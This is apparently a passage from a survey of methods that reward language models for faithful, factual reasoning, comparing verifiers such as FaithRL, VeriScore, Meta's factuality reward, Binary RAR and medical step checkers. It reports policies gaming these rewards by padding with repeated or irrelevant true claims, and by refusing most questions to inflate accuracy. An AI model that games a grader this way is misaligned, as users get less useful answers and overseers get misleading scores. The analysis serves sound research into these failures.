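Pham and colleagues applied a similar verdict to individual reasoning steps. In their benchmark, GRACE, the policy receives the source passages along with the question. A step passes if each of its claims is either directly supported by the passages or validly deduced from them alone. REVEAL's annotators judged facts and inferences separately, but GRACE uses one label for both.

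This definition excludes outside knowledge, even when it is correct. In one example, the task is to name the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The model correctly answers Stockholm Arlanda, reasoning that the team comes from Bromma, a district of Stockholm. The step fails because Bromma's location isn't in any of the passages. This standard makes sense for a system that must answer only from supplied documents, but it would be odd for general reasoning.

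Three language models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and one Gemma 4 model, labelled the steps for training. In 79.2% of cases, all three agreed on whether a step was supported. The researchers preferred to train on reasoning where all three agreed, and filled the gaps with cases where two did. Human annotators worked in pairs on the disputed reasoning in the test set and reached a kappa of 0.82, far above the agreement in REVEAL. They had the exact passages the model had used and could first set aside reasoning that didn't suit the task, which may explain part of the difference.

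The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on the agreed labels and used it as the verifier. During training, a policy's reward was a score for its final answer plus the share of its steps that the verifier passed. The table gives the average share of supported steps, first as rated by a Qwen judge and then by a Gemma judge.

| Policy size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
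|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

Rewarding only answers raised the smallest policy's answer score from 17.7 to 39.1 on questions that combine facts from several passages, but lowered its share of supported steps by three or four points. Adding the step reward brought that share well above its starting level and raised the answer score slightly further, to 40.1. The larger policies gained much less, and rewarding only answers did not lower the share of supported steps in the 4-billion-parameter policy.

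The two judges are not very independent of the reward. Both come from the model families that labelled the verifier's training data, and the Qwen judge itself labelled some of it. If the labelling models make the same mistakes about what counts as support, the verifier will learn those mistakes, the policy will adapt to them, and the judges will accept the results. Agreement between the Qwen and Gemma judges is weak reassurance because the researchers built the training set mainly from cases on which these models already agreed.

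The measure is also, like the reward, the share of steps that pass, so easy restatements of the passages would raise both. But the answers improved too, and they are scored against an answer key rather than by the judges, which suggests that restatements don't explain all of the gain. To find out how much the steps improved, the researchers would need people to grade the trained policy's reasoning, as Roit and colleagues did with summaries.

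### FaithRL and the cost of repetition

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a supplied text. Their method, FaithRL, treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. The verifier is HHEM-2.1, an existing model for detecting unsupported statements. The basic reward for each sentence depends on the final answer:

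| Final answer | Sentence supported by the text | Sentence not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1, minus penalties for repetition | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

As with Posterior GRPO, a policy therefore can't earn anything from well-supported steps that lead to a wrong answer.

HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence only with the text, not with earlier steps, so it may well reject a sound inference whose premises are spread over several sentences. The reward also has no neutral value for remarks such as "Wait, I need to think", although the judge that later scored the reasoning had a neutral label for them.

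FaithRL adds a procedure called truncated resampling. When the verifier rejects a sentence, the policy generates a new continuation from the point just before it. Training then compares the original and new continuations, which share all the text before the rejected sentence.

The next table shows averages over five question sets. The first figure is the percentage of final answers that the judge, Qwen3-32B, labeled faithful to the text, and the second is a score for overlap with the correct answer.

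| Policy | Before training | Answer reward only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5 billion | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The reasoning also improved. On one set of questions about news stories, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when its answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when its answer was wrong. This is somewhat better evidence than the GRACE result because the judge was not the verifier used in training. However, the judge is still a single language model, and Nie, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such judges have their own biases.

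The researchers also had master's students check the reasoning in 200 responses sentence by sentence. HHEM-2.1 had 86% precision and 83% recall against the students' labels, so the policy received a fair number of wrong grades.

The step reward does not explain all of the gains. When the researchers removed resampling and kept the rest, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful only 67.2% of the time, about the same as before training and ten points lower than with the answer reward alone. Its answer score was still much higher than with the answer reward alone, at 54.3 against 38.7. The chance to retry a rejected step seems to have mattered more for faithfulness than the step reward did.

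The step reward also encouraged padding. Asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier, the policy repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam had directed the first and Henri Colpi the second, and that this matched the information provided. It mentioned dates for both men once but never compared them. The verifier correctly marked the repeated sentences as supported by the text, but it didn't check whether a step made progress, which OpenAI's labellers had to judge for every line.

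Nie, Deng and colleagues replaced that judgement with a formula. For each supported sentence, a separate model finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence counts as a return to the old one, and the $n$-th return earns

$$\max(0,\ 1 - 0.2n)$$

The first paraphrase of a sentence earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. A second penalty targets repeated strings of words. For the DeepSeek model, the paraphrase check detected padding at a rate of 15.5% during training. Removing this check lowered the share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9%, and removing the penalty for repeated strings lowered it to 74.1%.

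The formula measures novelty, which is a rough substitute for usefulness. A new but irrelevant fact from the text still gets the full +1, while a useful reminder of an earlier fact may lose part of its reward. The researchers chose the values 0.9 and 0.2 by comparing results on the same five question sets they used to report FaithRL's performance.

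## Training models on claims checked against search results

In the previous section's experiments, the verifier received a text to check each sentence against. When a policy answers from memory, the verifier has to find the evidence itself, usually by searching Wikipedia or the web. Researchers first built tools for this to measure models' accuracy, and later used the measurements as rewards.

### From an answer to a score

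The three best-known tools, FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, all extract claims, search for evidence and combine the verdicts into a score, but their developers made different choices at each stage.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits answers into very short statements because a single sentence often mixes truth and error, as 40% of sentences did in biographies written by ChatGPT. The score is the share of these statements that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues say the score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a statement, that every statement matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They tested the method on biographies because these assumptions mostly hold there.

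SAFE followed in 2024 and was meant for a wider range of topics. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE kept almost the same instructions for splitting answers but searched Google, so it needed an extra stage to replace vague references such as "his film" with names. It also added a check that drops claims irrelevant to the question.

Song and colleagues built VeriScore in response. It extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, including the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor skips opinions, advice and fiction. It receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can fill in names without a separate stage.

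| Stage | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims to extract | Everything | Everything | Only verifiable events and states |
| Making claims stand alone | No, since the subject's Wikipedia page is known | A model rewrites each claim | The extractor reads nearby sentences |
| Relevance | Human raters can mark a claim irrelevant | A model drops irrelevant claims | No check |
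| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google | Up to ten Google results |
| Final score | Share of claims supported | Share and number supported | Share and number supported |

How finely a tool splits a sentence into claims affects the score, just as the boundaries between steps do. SAFE split one sentence about a museum on Saint Helena into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last claim is wrong, the sentence scores 0.75.

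The tools also treat a true but irrelevant claim in three ways. The human version of FActScore counts it against the answer. Raters found 50.0% of ChatGPT's output supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, and the published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of those three percentages. The rest of the output was refusals. SAFE leaves an irrelevant claim out of the calculation. VeriScore counts it in the answer's favour if the search results support it.

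Song and colleagues dropped the relevance check because it removed too many relevant claims. When they ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and they considered 58% of the removed claims relevant. For example, in an answer to a question about how the most beautiful castles looked inside, SAFE dropped the claim that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built from 1232 to 1239. Song and colleagues call this a mistake because the castle is relevant, but one could also defend the removal, since the dates don't describe the interior.

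To combine the verdicts, SAFE and VeriScore use a score called F1@K. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is precision and $R$ measures whether the answer is detailed enough. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so the amount of detail required depends on how many claims the other models' answers contain.

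### When the search finds nothing

Song and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 320 claims against the search results. The annotators found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". A policy trained on this label therefore gets the same grade for a claim that the evidence refutes as for one that the evidence doesn't mention.

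Few of the inconclusive claims could be shown to be false. Song and colleagues searched further for evidence on 15 of them. Two were too vague to check, and reading a full web page confirmed one. For the other 12, more searching found only weak evidence against one claim. As with the unsupported steps in REVEAL, the "inconclusive" label is little indication of whether a claim is true.

In a sample of 80 claims, those with support resembled encyclopedia entries, such as a statement about when Indigenous women in Australia gained the vote. Those without support often connected two things. For example, the search may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship and had a reputation as a martial artist, but not that the victory "solidified" the reputation. A reward based on these verdicts would therefore probably train a policy to make fewer claims about causes and significance and more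 about dates, places and names. That would be a serious drawback in reasoning, where many steps connect facts.

FActScore's raters sometimes went further and treated a claim's absence from Wikipedia as evidence that it was false. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 unsupported claims from a search-based AI system. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Raters counted another seven as errors because the relevant page would have mentioned them if they were true. This is reasonable for a film missing from an actress's list of roles, but less so for a claim about an actor's donations to charity, which was one of the seven.

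### Meta's factuality reward

The obvious reward to build from these tools is precision, the share of claims that are supported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in 2025, why this tends to shorten answers. An answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect score as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to get right. When they trained a model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question, its average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

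Rewarding detail as well creates another loophole, because a model can give a precise and detailed answer that barely addresses the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The reward they settled on has three parts:

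$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so the steps here are the claims in that answer, and the reasoning before it is not graded separately.

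The added 1 looks like a technicality, but it gives the policy a reason to pad. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores

$$\frac{5}{5+1} \approx 0.83$$

If the policy adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to

$$\frac{15}{15+1} \approx 0.94$$

Meta set $\mu$ to 0.1 in its main model. If the judge prefers the short answer to the reference and rejects the padded one, the short answer's total becomes 0.93, still slightly below 0.94.

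The incentive is much larger when the policy can make few correct claims about the subject. Suppose it makes three claims and the search results support only one. The precision term is 1/4, or 0.25. Adding ten easy facts about something else raises it to 11/14, or 0.79, and a bonus of 0.1 can't offset that gain. This fits the Wildes example, in which the model wrote that it had few details about the man and then moved on to general facts.

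The table shows how different versions of the reward affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The results are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
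| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

With the precision term alone, answers contained more supported claims but had a lower win rate, which suggests that readers would probably have liked them less. Adding the detail term improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but lowered the win rate further. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. Anyone who looked only at the two factual measures would have chosen the version with both terms, which had the lowest win rate in the table.

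The relevance bonus largely fixed this, and the researchers rewarded their main model for precision and relevance. They left out the detail term, although the precision term still favours longer answers. The main model made half as many unsupported claims as the untrained model and about a quarter more supported ones.

These gains are large, but VeriScore was used both to measure them and to provide the training reward. The researchers ran it with different models in training and in testing, which rules out some kinds of overfitting but not a bias shared by both, such as the preference for encyclopedic claims. They didn't have people check the results because they estimated it would cost about $4 per answer.

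### An attempt to reproduce five methods

Amatya, Setty and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce Meta's method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They first rebuilt each method as its developers had described it, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

Amatya and colleagues reproduced some of the published results. FLAME made answers more factual, but it did not preserve helpfulness as claimed. Its win rate against ordinary training was 37.7%, not the published 51.2%. The released FactAlign model outperformed the model it was trained from, but the version that Amatya and colleagues trained did worse than its own starting model. FAITH, which trains on short questions, improved results on only two of four datasets.

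A model's accuracy score can rise while it gets fewer answers right, as happened with KnowRL. Its developers reported that accuracy on a set of short factual questions rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. This measure excludes questions that the model declines to answer. In Amatya and colleagues' test, the share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions.

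Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train the same Llama model that Meta had used, and compared the results on two sets of short questions and two sets that call for long answers. Almost nothing improved significantly. FAITH had high precision on biographies because the model had learned to reply in a word or two, averaging 0.4 supported claims per answer. The only other significant gain was for Meta's method, whose F1@K on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342 once irrelevant claims no longer counted. That gain disappeared when the researchers recalculated $K$ with one more model in the pool.

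### How often irrelevant claims appeared

For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. For Meta's method, 36% of biographies did. A model trained on a version of Meta's reward without the relevance bonus was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it wasn't sure it knew of him and explained what garden designers do, an answer that scored 0.93 on the reward's precision term.

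When irrelevant claims no longer earned credit, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. These figures are upper limits because, in a human check, the language model that judged relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

Amatya and colleagues describe the irrelevant claims as reward hacking, and such claims clearly do raise the reward. But their comparison gives little sign that training caused them. On biographies, excluding irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per answer by 1.4 for the untrained model and 1.1 for the model trained with Meta's reward. On the general questions, the drops were 4.0 and 4.4. Meta's own experiments are better evidence of hacking, because the win rate fell when the researchers left out the relevance bonus.

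### Changing the evidence and checking the verdicts

The choice of source had a larger effect than any of the training methods. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies' claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and for the untrained model it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The ranking also changed, with Meta's method moving from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

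Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims they both judged. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. They judged claims by the search results rather than their own knowledge, so about a third of the rejections were wrong by VeriScore's own standard. That third does not include true claims rejected because the search found no evidence for them.

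If these rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would mean that about 57% of claims were actually supported, because VeriScore would have rejected many supported ones. This estimate is rough because it uses only the cases where both people agreed. It suggests that, in training, VeriScore seldom rewards an unsupported claim but often penalises a supported one. A policy can respond by making fewer claims, or by making the kind that VeriScore recognises most easily.

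### What the reproduction leaves open

The reproduction is weaker evidence about Meta's method than about how researchers measure factuality. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of what Meta used, and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward hardly rose during their first run. They ran each method once on the common benchmark, with one base model, and had to replace several components that the developers hadn't released. They say the result shows the limits of a tenth of the training, not of the method. The study therefore doesn't refute Meta's reported gains.

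The same untrained Llama model also had different starting scores in the two set-ups. Its precision on biographies was 25.9% in Meta's tests and about 35% in the reproduction. The reproduction used more prompts and different evaluation runs, either of which could have contributed to the difference. A gap of about nine points before any training makes it hard to compare gains between papers.

Another team got better results from Meta's approach. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. Across five sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score rose from 61.5 to 68.0. Qwen3-14B gained less than two points, and two smaller Qwen models gained nothing. The reward can therefore work outside Meta, at least by VeriScore's own measure, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model.

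### Penalising only contradictions

One alternative is to accept claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that does this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A language model compares the whole answer with the retrieved documents. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

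A rule that rejects only contradicted claims accepts any claim the documents don't mention, whether it is true or false. Annotators found support for 176 of VeriScore's 320 claims, and VeriScore's rule would accept only those. The looser rule would accept 311, or 304 if it also rejected the seven claims with evidence on both sides.

Padding can't raise the score under this reward, because an answer without contradictions already has the maximum and each added claim is another chance to fail. This also favours short answers. If each claim had an independent 3% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with 30 claims would pass 40% of the time and one with 14 claims 65% of the time. The policy also learns nothing from an all-or-nothing score when every answer in a group contains an error, which is likely to happen most often on obscure subjects.

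In the researchers' tests, the policy mostly dropped incorrect claims. Biographies by Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Across two sets of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward reduced that share nearly as much, to 40.6%, but it lowered the model's score on a general test of helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 for Binary RAR.

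"I don't know" also earns the full reward, because it contradicts nothing. On a set of short questions about obscure facts, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. For many users that would be a good trade. The drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, helps stop the model from becoming even less informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

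Both parts of the rule seem necessary. The researchers also tried a reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. Like the rule, this reward didn't penalize claims that the evidence didn't address, but the policy raised the share by adding true statements that had little to do with the question.

Which errors count depends on the retrieved documents, which the developers fixed before training. For each prompt, they searched Google using a reference response already in their dataset and saved up to ten pages. If the policy makes a mistake about something the reference response didn't discuss, the saved pages are less likely to contradict it. The choice of reference response therefore affects which false claims the verifier can catch.

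Other results for this reward are less encouraging. In runs by Luo and colleagues, Binary RAR raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B by 6.6 points but had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B and slightly lowered the score of Qwen3-4B. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large improvements for both Qwen3 models. The score used by Luo and colleagues also counts supported claims, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the number of correct claims hardly changed.

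### Charging for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, make the policy pay for every claim. An answer with $N$ claims earns

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if VeriScore finds support for claim $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A supported claim adds 0.4 and an unsupported one costs 0.6, so it pays to make a claim only if the chance that the verifier will support it is above 60%. Liu and Wang chose that figure, and it sets how sure the policy should be before it says something.

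The 60% threshold applies to the probability that the verifier will accept a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the search supports 70% of true claims about some subject and no false ones. The policy then needs to be about 86% sure that a claim is true before making it, because 0.86 × 0.7 is roughly 0.6. If the search supports fewer than 60% of true claims of a certain type, the policy loses on average by making them, even when it is certain they are true. This may well be the case for claims about causes.

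On its own, the sum rewards padding even more than Meta's precision term does. Five supported claims earn 2.0, and adding ten supported but irrelevant ones raises the total to 6.0. Liu and Wang therefore have a small language model score the answer on relevance, whether its claims are verifiable, and whether they match the answering model's reasoning. If any score is too low, the whole answer gets −1. Whether padding is still rewarded depends almost entirely on how strictly the small model judges relevance.

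The method also trains the policy to attach a confidence to each claim, so that it can leave out the doubtful ones. Liu and Wang report accuracy of 65.9% on biographies, which they present as a 39.9% improvement over Meta's method at 47.1%. Meta's own paper reports the same 47.1%, but for a model that scored 25.9% before training, while Liu and Wang's model scored 45.7% before training. Both methods therefore gained about 20 points.

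### Rewarding what the model already knew

Researchers at Baidu moved the searching to before training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, call their method KLCF. It aims to make a model state more of what it already knows and less of what it doesn't. They prepare the reward as follows:

1. The starting model answers each question eight times.
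2. A second model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier checks each claim against a copy of Wikipedia and labels it "support", "refute" or "not enough info".
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist for that question.
5. The supported and refuted claims become training data for a small model that estimates whether a claim is true.

During training, the main version bases a quarter of the policy's factual reward on covering the checklist, a quarter on not contradicting it, and half on making claims that the small model rates as true. The policy also receives smaller rewards for format, length and general quality. Since no search takes place at this stage, grading an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore.

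The checklist directly addresses the Wildes problem, because a policy can't cover facts about Leon Wildes by reciting immigration law. But the third part of the reward is an average over all the claims in the answer, so adding easy true claims can still raise it. If five claims average 0.6, adding ten that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8.

Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes. With only the small model's estimates as the factual reward, precision on one set of questions rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, which measures how much the answers cover, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. With only the checklist, precision was 42.4% and recall was 67.8%. The main version reached 55.2% precision and 68.1% recall, better than the starting model on both.

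The policy can earn credit only for facts that appear in the starting model's eight attempts, that Wikipedia covers, and that the filter rates as important. If a key fact is missing from all eight attempts, the checklist won't include it. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express its existing knowledge honestly, not to learn new facts. They also acknowledge that some of the starting model's errors could survive, although the check against Wikipedia should remove many of them.

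Claims labeled "not enough info" go into neither the checklist nor the training data, so the small model doesn't learn to treat unsupported claims as false. When the policy later makes such a claim, the small model has to guess based on the claim's resemblance to ones that Wikipedia supported or contradicted.

The next table compares the four rewards on a simple case. An answer makes five supported claims, and the policy adds a sixth that is true and relevant, but the search finds no evidence for or against it.

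| Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's precision term | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 |
| Cost per claim | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| KLCF | Depends on the checklist | Checklist credit unchanged; the small model guesses |

### From claims in the answer to steps in the reasoning

All four rewards check only the facts in the policy's final answer. The policy's reasoning may include doubtful facts that are later dropped or carried into the answer, but the rewards don't grade them where they first appear. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest grading individual sentences of the reasoning in future work.

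Luo and colleagues do apply search to the reasoning, but they use the results to build training data instead of a reward. They use VeriScore to score each step by the share of its claims that the search supports. They label steps above a threshold "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to use only the reliable steps. A model trained on these examples learns to label its own steps as it reasons and to leave doubtful material out of the answer.

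The average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1 with this training, while neither the VeriScore reward nor Binary RAR improved it noticeably. The policy can still explore a doubtful idea without losing reward. However, a true step that the search can't support gets the label "unreliable", so the model learns to leave it out. The label also covers only the facts in a step, so checking them will not reveal a wrong conclusion drawn from well-supported facts.

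## Medical reasoning checked against clinical evidence

The search-based verifiers in the previous section treat most search results alike, but evidence-based medicine ranks evidence explicitly. A doctor should generally trust a review of several trials over a single trial, and a trial over one expert's opinion. Professional bodies then write guidelines based on the evidence. A medical verifier could use the same ranking to grade a step. Even if it doesn't, its developers have to name the sources they accept.

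*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) checks each step against documents retrieved in advance. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-TIV, a verifier that searches while it judges. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) grades how well the policy looks for evidence and uses it.

| | Med-PRM | Med-TIV | FaithMed |
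|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted sources | Clinical guidelines, textbooks, the clinicians' reference StatPearls, a rare-disease collection | Textbooks and abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research | Guidelines, textbooks, StatPearls, PubMed, Wikipedia |
| Who wrote the standard | The researchers | The researchers | Clinicians, then a language model, then a medical expert |
| Who applies it | A small model trained on Gemini's labels | A small model trained to search | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
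| What receives a grade | Each step | The whole solution | Each turn of thinking and searching |

### Med-PRM and its fixed documents

For each question, Med-PRM retrieves 100 passages from each of its four collections, keeps the 32 most relevant and cuts them to about 3,000 tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash receives these passages, the question and the correct answer, and labels each reasoning step 1 or 0. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20. Yun and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labels. This model receives the same kind of passages but not the correct answer.

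The paper's subtitle calls the rewards "guideline-verified", but guidelines are only one of the four collections and are ranked against the others by relevance. Gemini must fail steps that lack a basis in medical evidence, but its instructions don't rank one kind of evidence above another. It must also fail any explanation that conflicts with the correct answer, so in the training labels the exam writers' answer takes precedence over the documents.

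Labelling by Gemini with reference passages works better than Monte Carlo labelling in some cases. In one example, a woman with an overactive thyroid has double vision and bulging eyes. The policy model correctly links her symptoms to thyroid disease in its first two steps, then gives the wrong mechanism in step 5. Monte Carlo labelling gives the early steps low scores because few continuations from them reach the correct answer. Gemini marked those steps correct and step 5 wrong, helped by a passage explaining which eye symptoms occur only in Graves' disease. Medical experts gave the same labels.

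Yun and colleagues compared the methods on 180 steps from six questions. Two senior medical students graded every step, and a physician with four years of experience reviewed their grades. On the harder questions, Med-PRM's labels correlated with the human grades at 0.71, compared with at most 0.34 for Monte Carlo labels. Six questions is a small sample, but the gap is large. The human graders had to fail any later step that relied on a critical error, whereas REVEAL's annotators judged each inference as if the earlier facts were true.

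Med-PRM helps choose among finished answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.8% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. A majority vote over 64 answers scored 74.9%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised this to 78.2%.

There is much less evidence that Med-PRM helps when it is used to train a policy. Training Llama on solutions that Med-PRM had ranked highly slightly lowered the average score of a single answer, to 67.2%, and raised the weighted-vote score by about one point, to 79.2%. Nearly all of the improvement over the original model therefore came from sampling 64 answers and voting.

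### How often Med-PRM rejects sound steps

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Med-PRM on solutions in which language models had planted errors and physicians had reviewed the labels. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps, but its overall score implies that it accepted only about 40% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4, the strongest general model in the comparison, caught 79.0% of the wrong steps and rejected far fewer correct ones. If Med-PRM's grades were used as a reward, they would penalise a lot of sound medical reasoning.

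The physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps in a blinded sample, with a kappa of 0.69. The researchers adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidates because their corrections didn't get that support. Like the agreement filters used in mathematics, this rule removes some cases where a physician noticed something the models missed.

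Zheng, Wang and colleagues also trained their own verifier on this kind of data. It caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. Step grading is generally weak at catching omissions. A solution that never asks about an allergy has no sentence about allergies to mark as wrong, so the verifier has to identify what the solution should have included.

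### Searching while judging

Med-TIV reads a solution, chooses what to search for, and can search again after reading the results. In one example, a man develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and the solution names a group of drugs called taxanes as the cause. Med-TIV looks up the side effects of cisplatin, a usual treatment for this cancer, finds that the drug can damage hearing, and rejects the solution.

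Med-TIV gives one verdict on the whole solution, so it is not strictly a step verifier. Its instructions are to check whether the reasoning contains any error, but during training it earns a reward when its verdict matches a label from the Med-PRM dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe these labels as human-annotated, although they appear to record whether the final answer matches the exam's answer key. If so, Med-TIV earns a reward for passing bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

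The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 wrote 32 solutions to each MedQA question, and a majority vote among them scored 66.4%. Voting only among the solutions that Med-TIV accepted scored 75.3%, compared with 70.0% when Med-PRM selected the solutions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave both verifiers the same sources, which left Med-PRM without its own collection of guidelines. The test therefore shows which method makes better use of abstracts and textbooks, but it is weaker evidence of how well the original Med-PRM performs.

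In a separate comparison, training the verifier without search raised Qwen's score from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it only to 70.5%. Med-TIV's decisions therefore seem to depend mostly on what the model has learned, not on the evidence it retrieves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may lack recent findings and region-specific guidelines.

### FaithMed and the stages of evidence-based medicine

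FaithMed grades the policy on five stages that doctors learn for using evidence: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the decision. Each stage has three yes-or-no criteria.

| Stage | Example of what passes |
|---|---|
| Ask | Narrowing a broad topic to the exact decision needed |
| Acquire | Searching for complications "in children" when the patient is a child |
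| Appraise | Pointing out that two passages recommend different numbers of tetanus doses in pregnancy |
| Apply | Explaining why an official vaccination guideline should outweigh a background article |
| Assess | Naming a trade-off, such as benefit against harm |

A step is one turn, in which the policy thinks and then either searches or answers. The judge applies only the stages that fit the turn. For example, it grades a first search on asking and acquiring, and a final answer based on retrieved passages on appraising, applying and assessing.

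The researchers and clinicians started with 26 criteria, and a language model scored 300 sample solutions on all of them. Based on the scores, the researchers merged criteria that gave nearly the same results, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that almost every solution met or almost none did. A medical expert edited the remaining 15. Removing criteria on which nearly all solutions score the same makes sense for training, but it can also remove a criterion for an important habit simply because the model that wrote the samples never showed that habit.

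FaithMed is the only one of the three systems whose standard explicitly rewards prioritizing the more authoritative source. The model must explain that choice, so it fails the criterion if it relies on the right guideline without saying why. Another criterion requires the model to name a tempting wrong diagnosis and reject it, so a model that goes straight to the right diagnosis loses credit. A model could learn to pretend to have considered a wrong diagnosis. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

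During training, each step's advantage combines the result of the final answer with the rubric score:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,A_{\text{rubric}}$$

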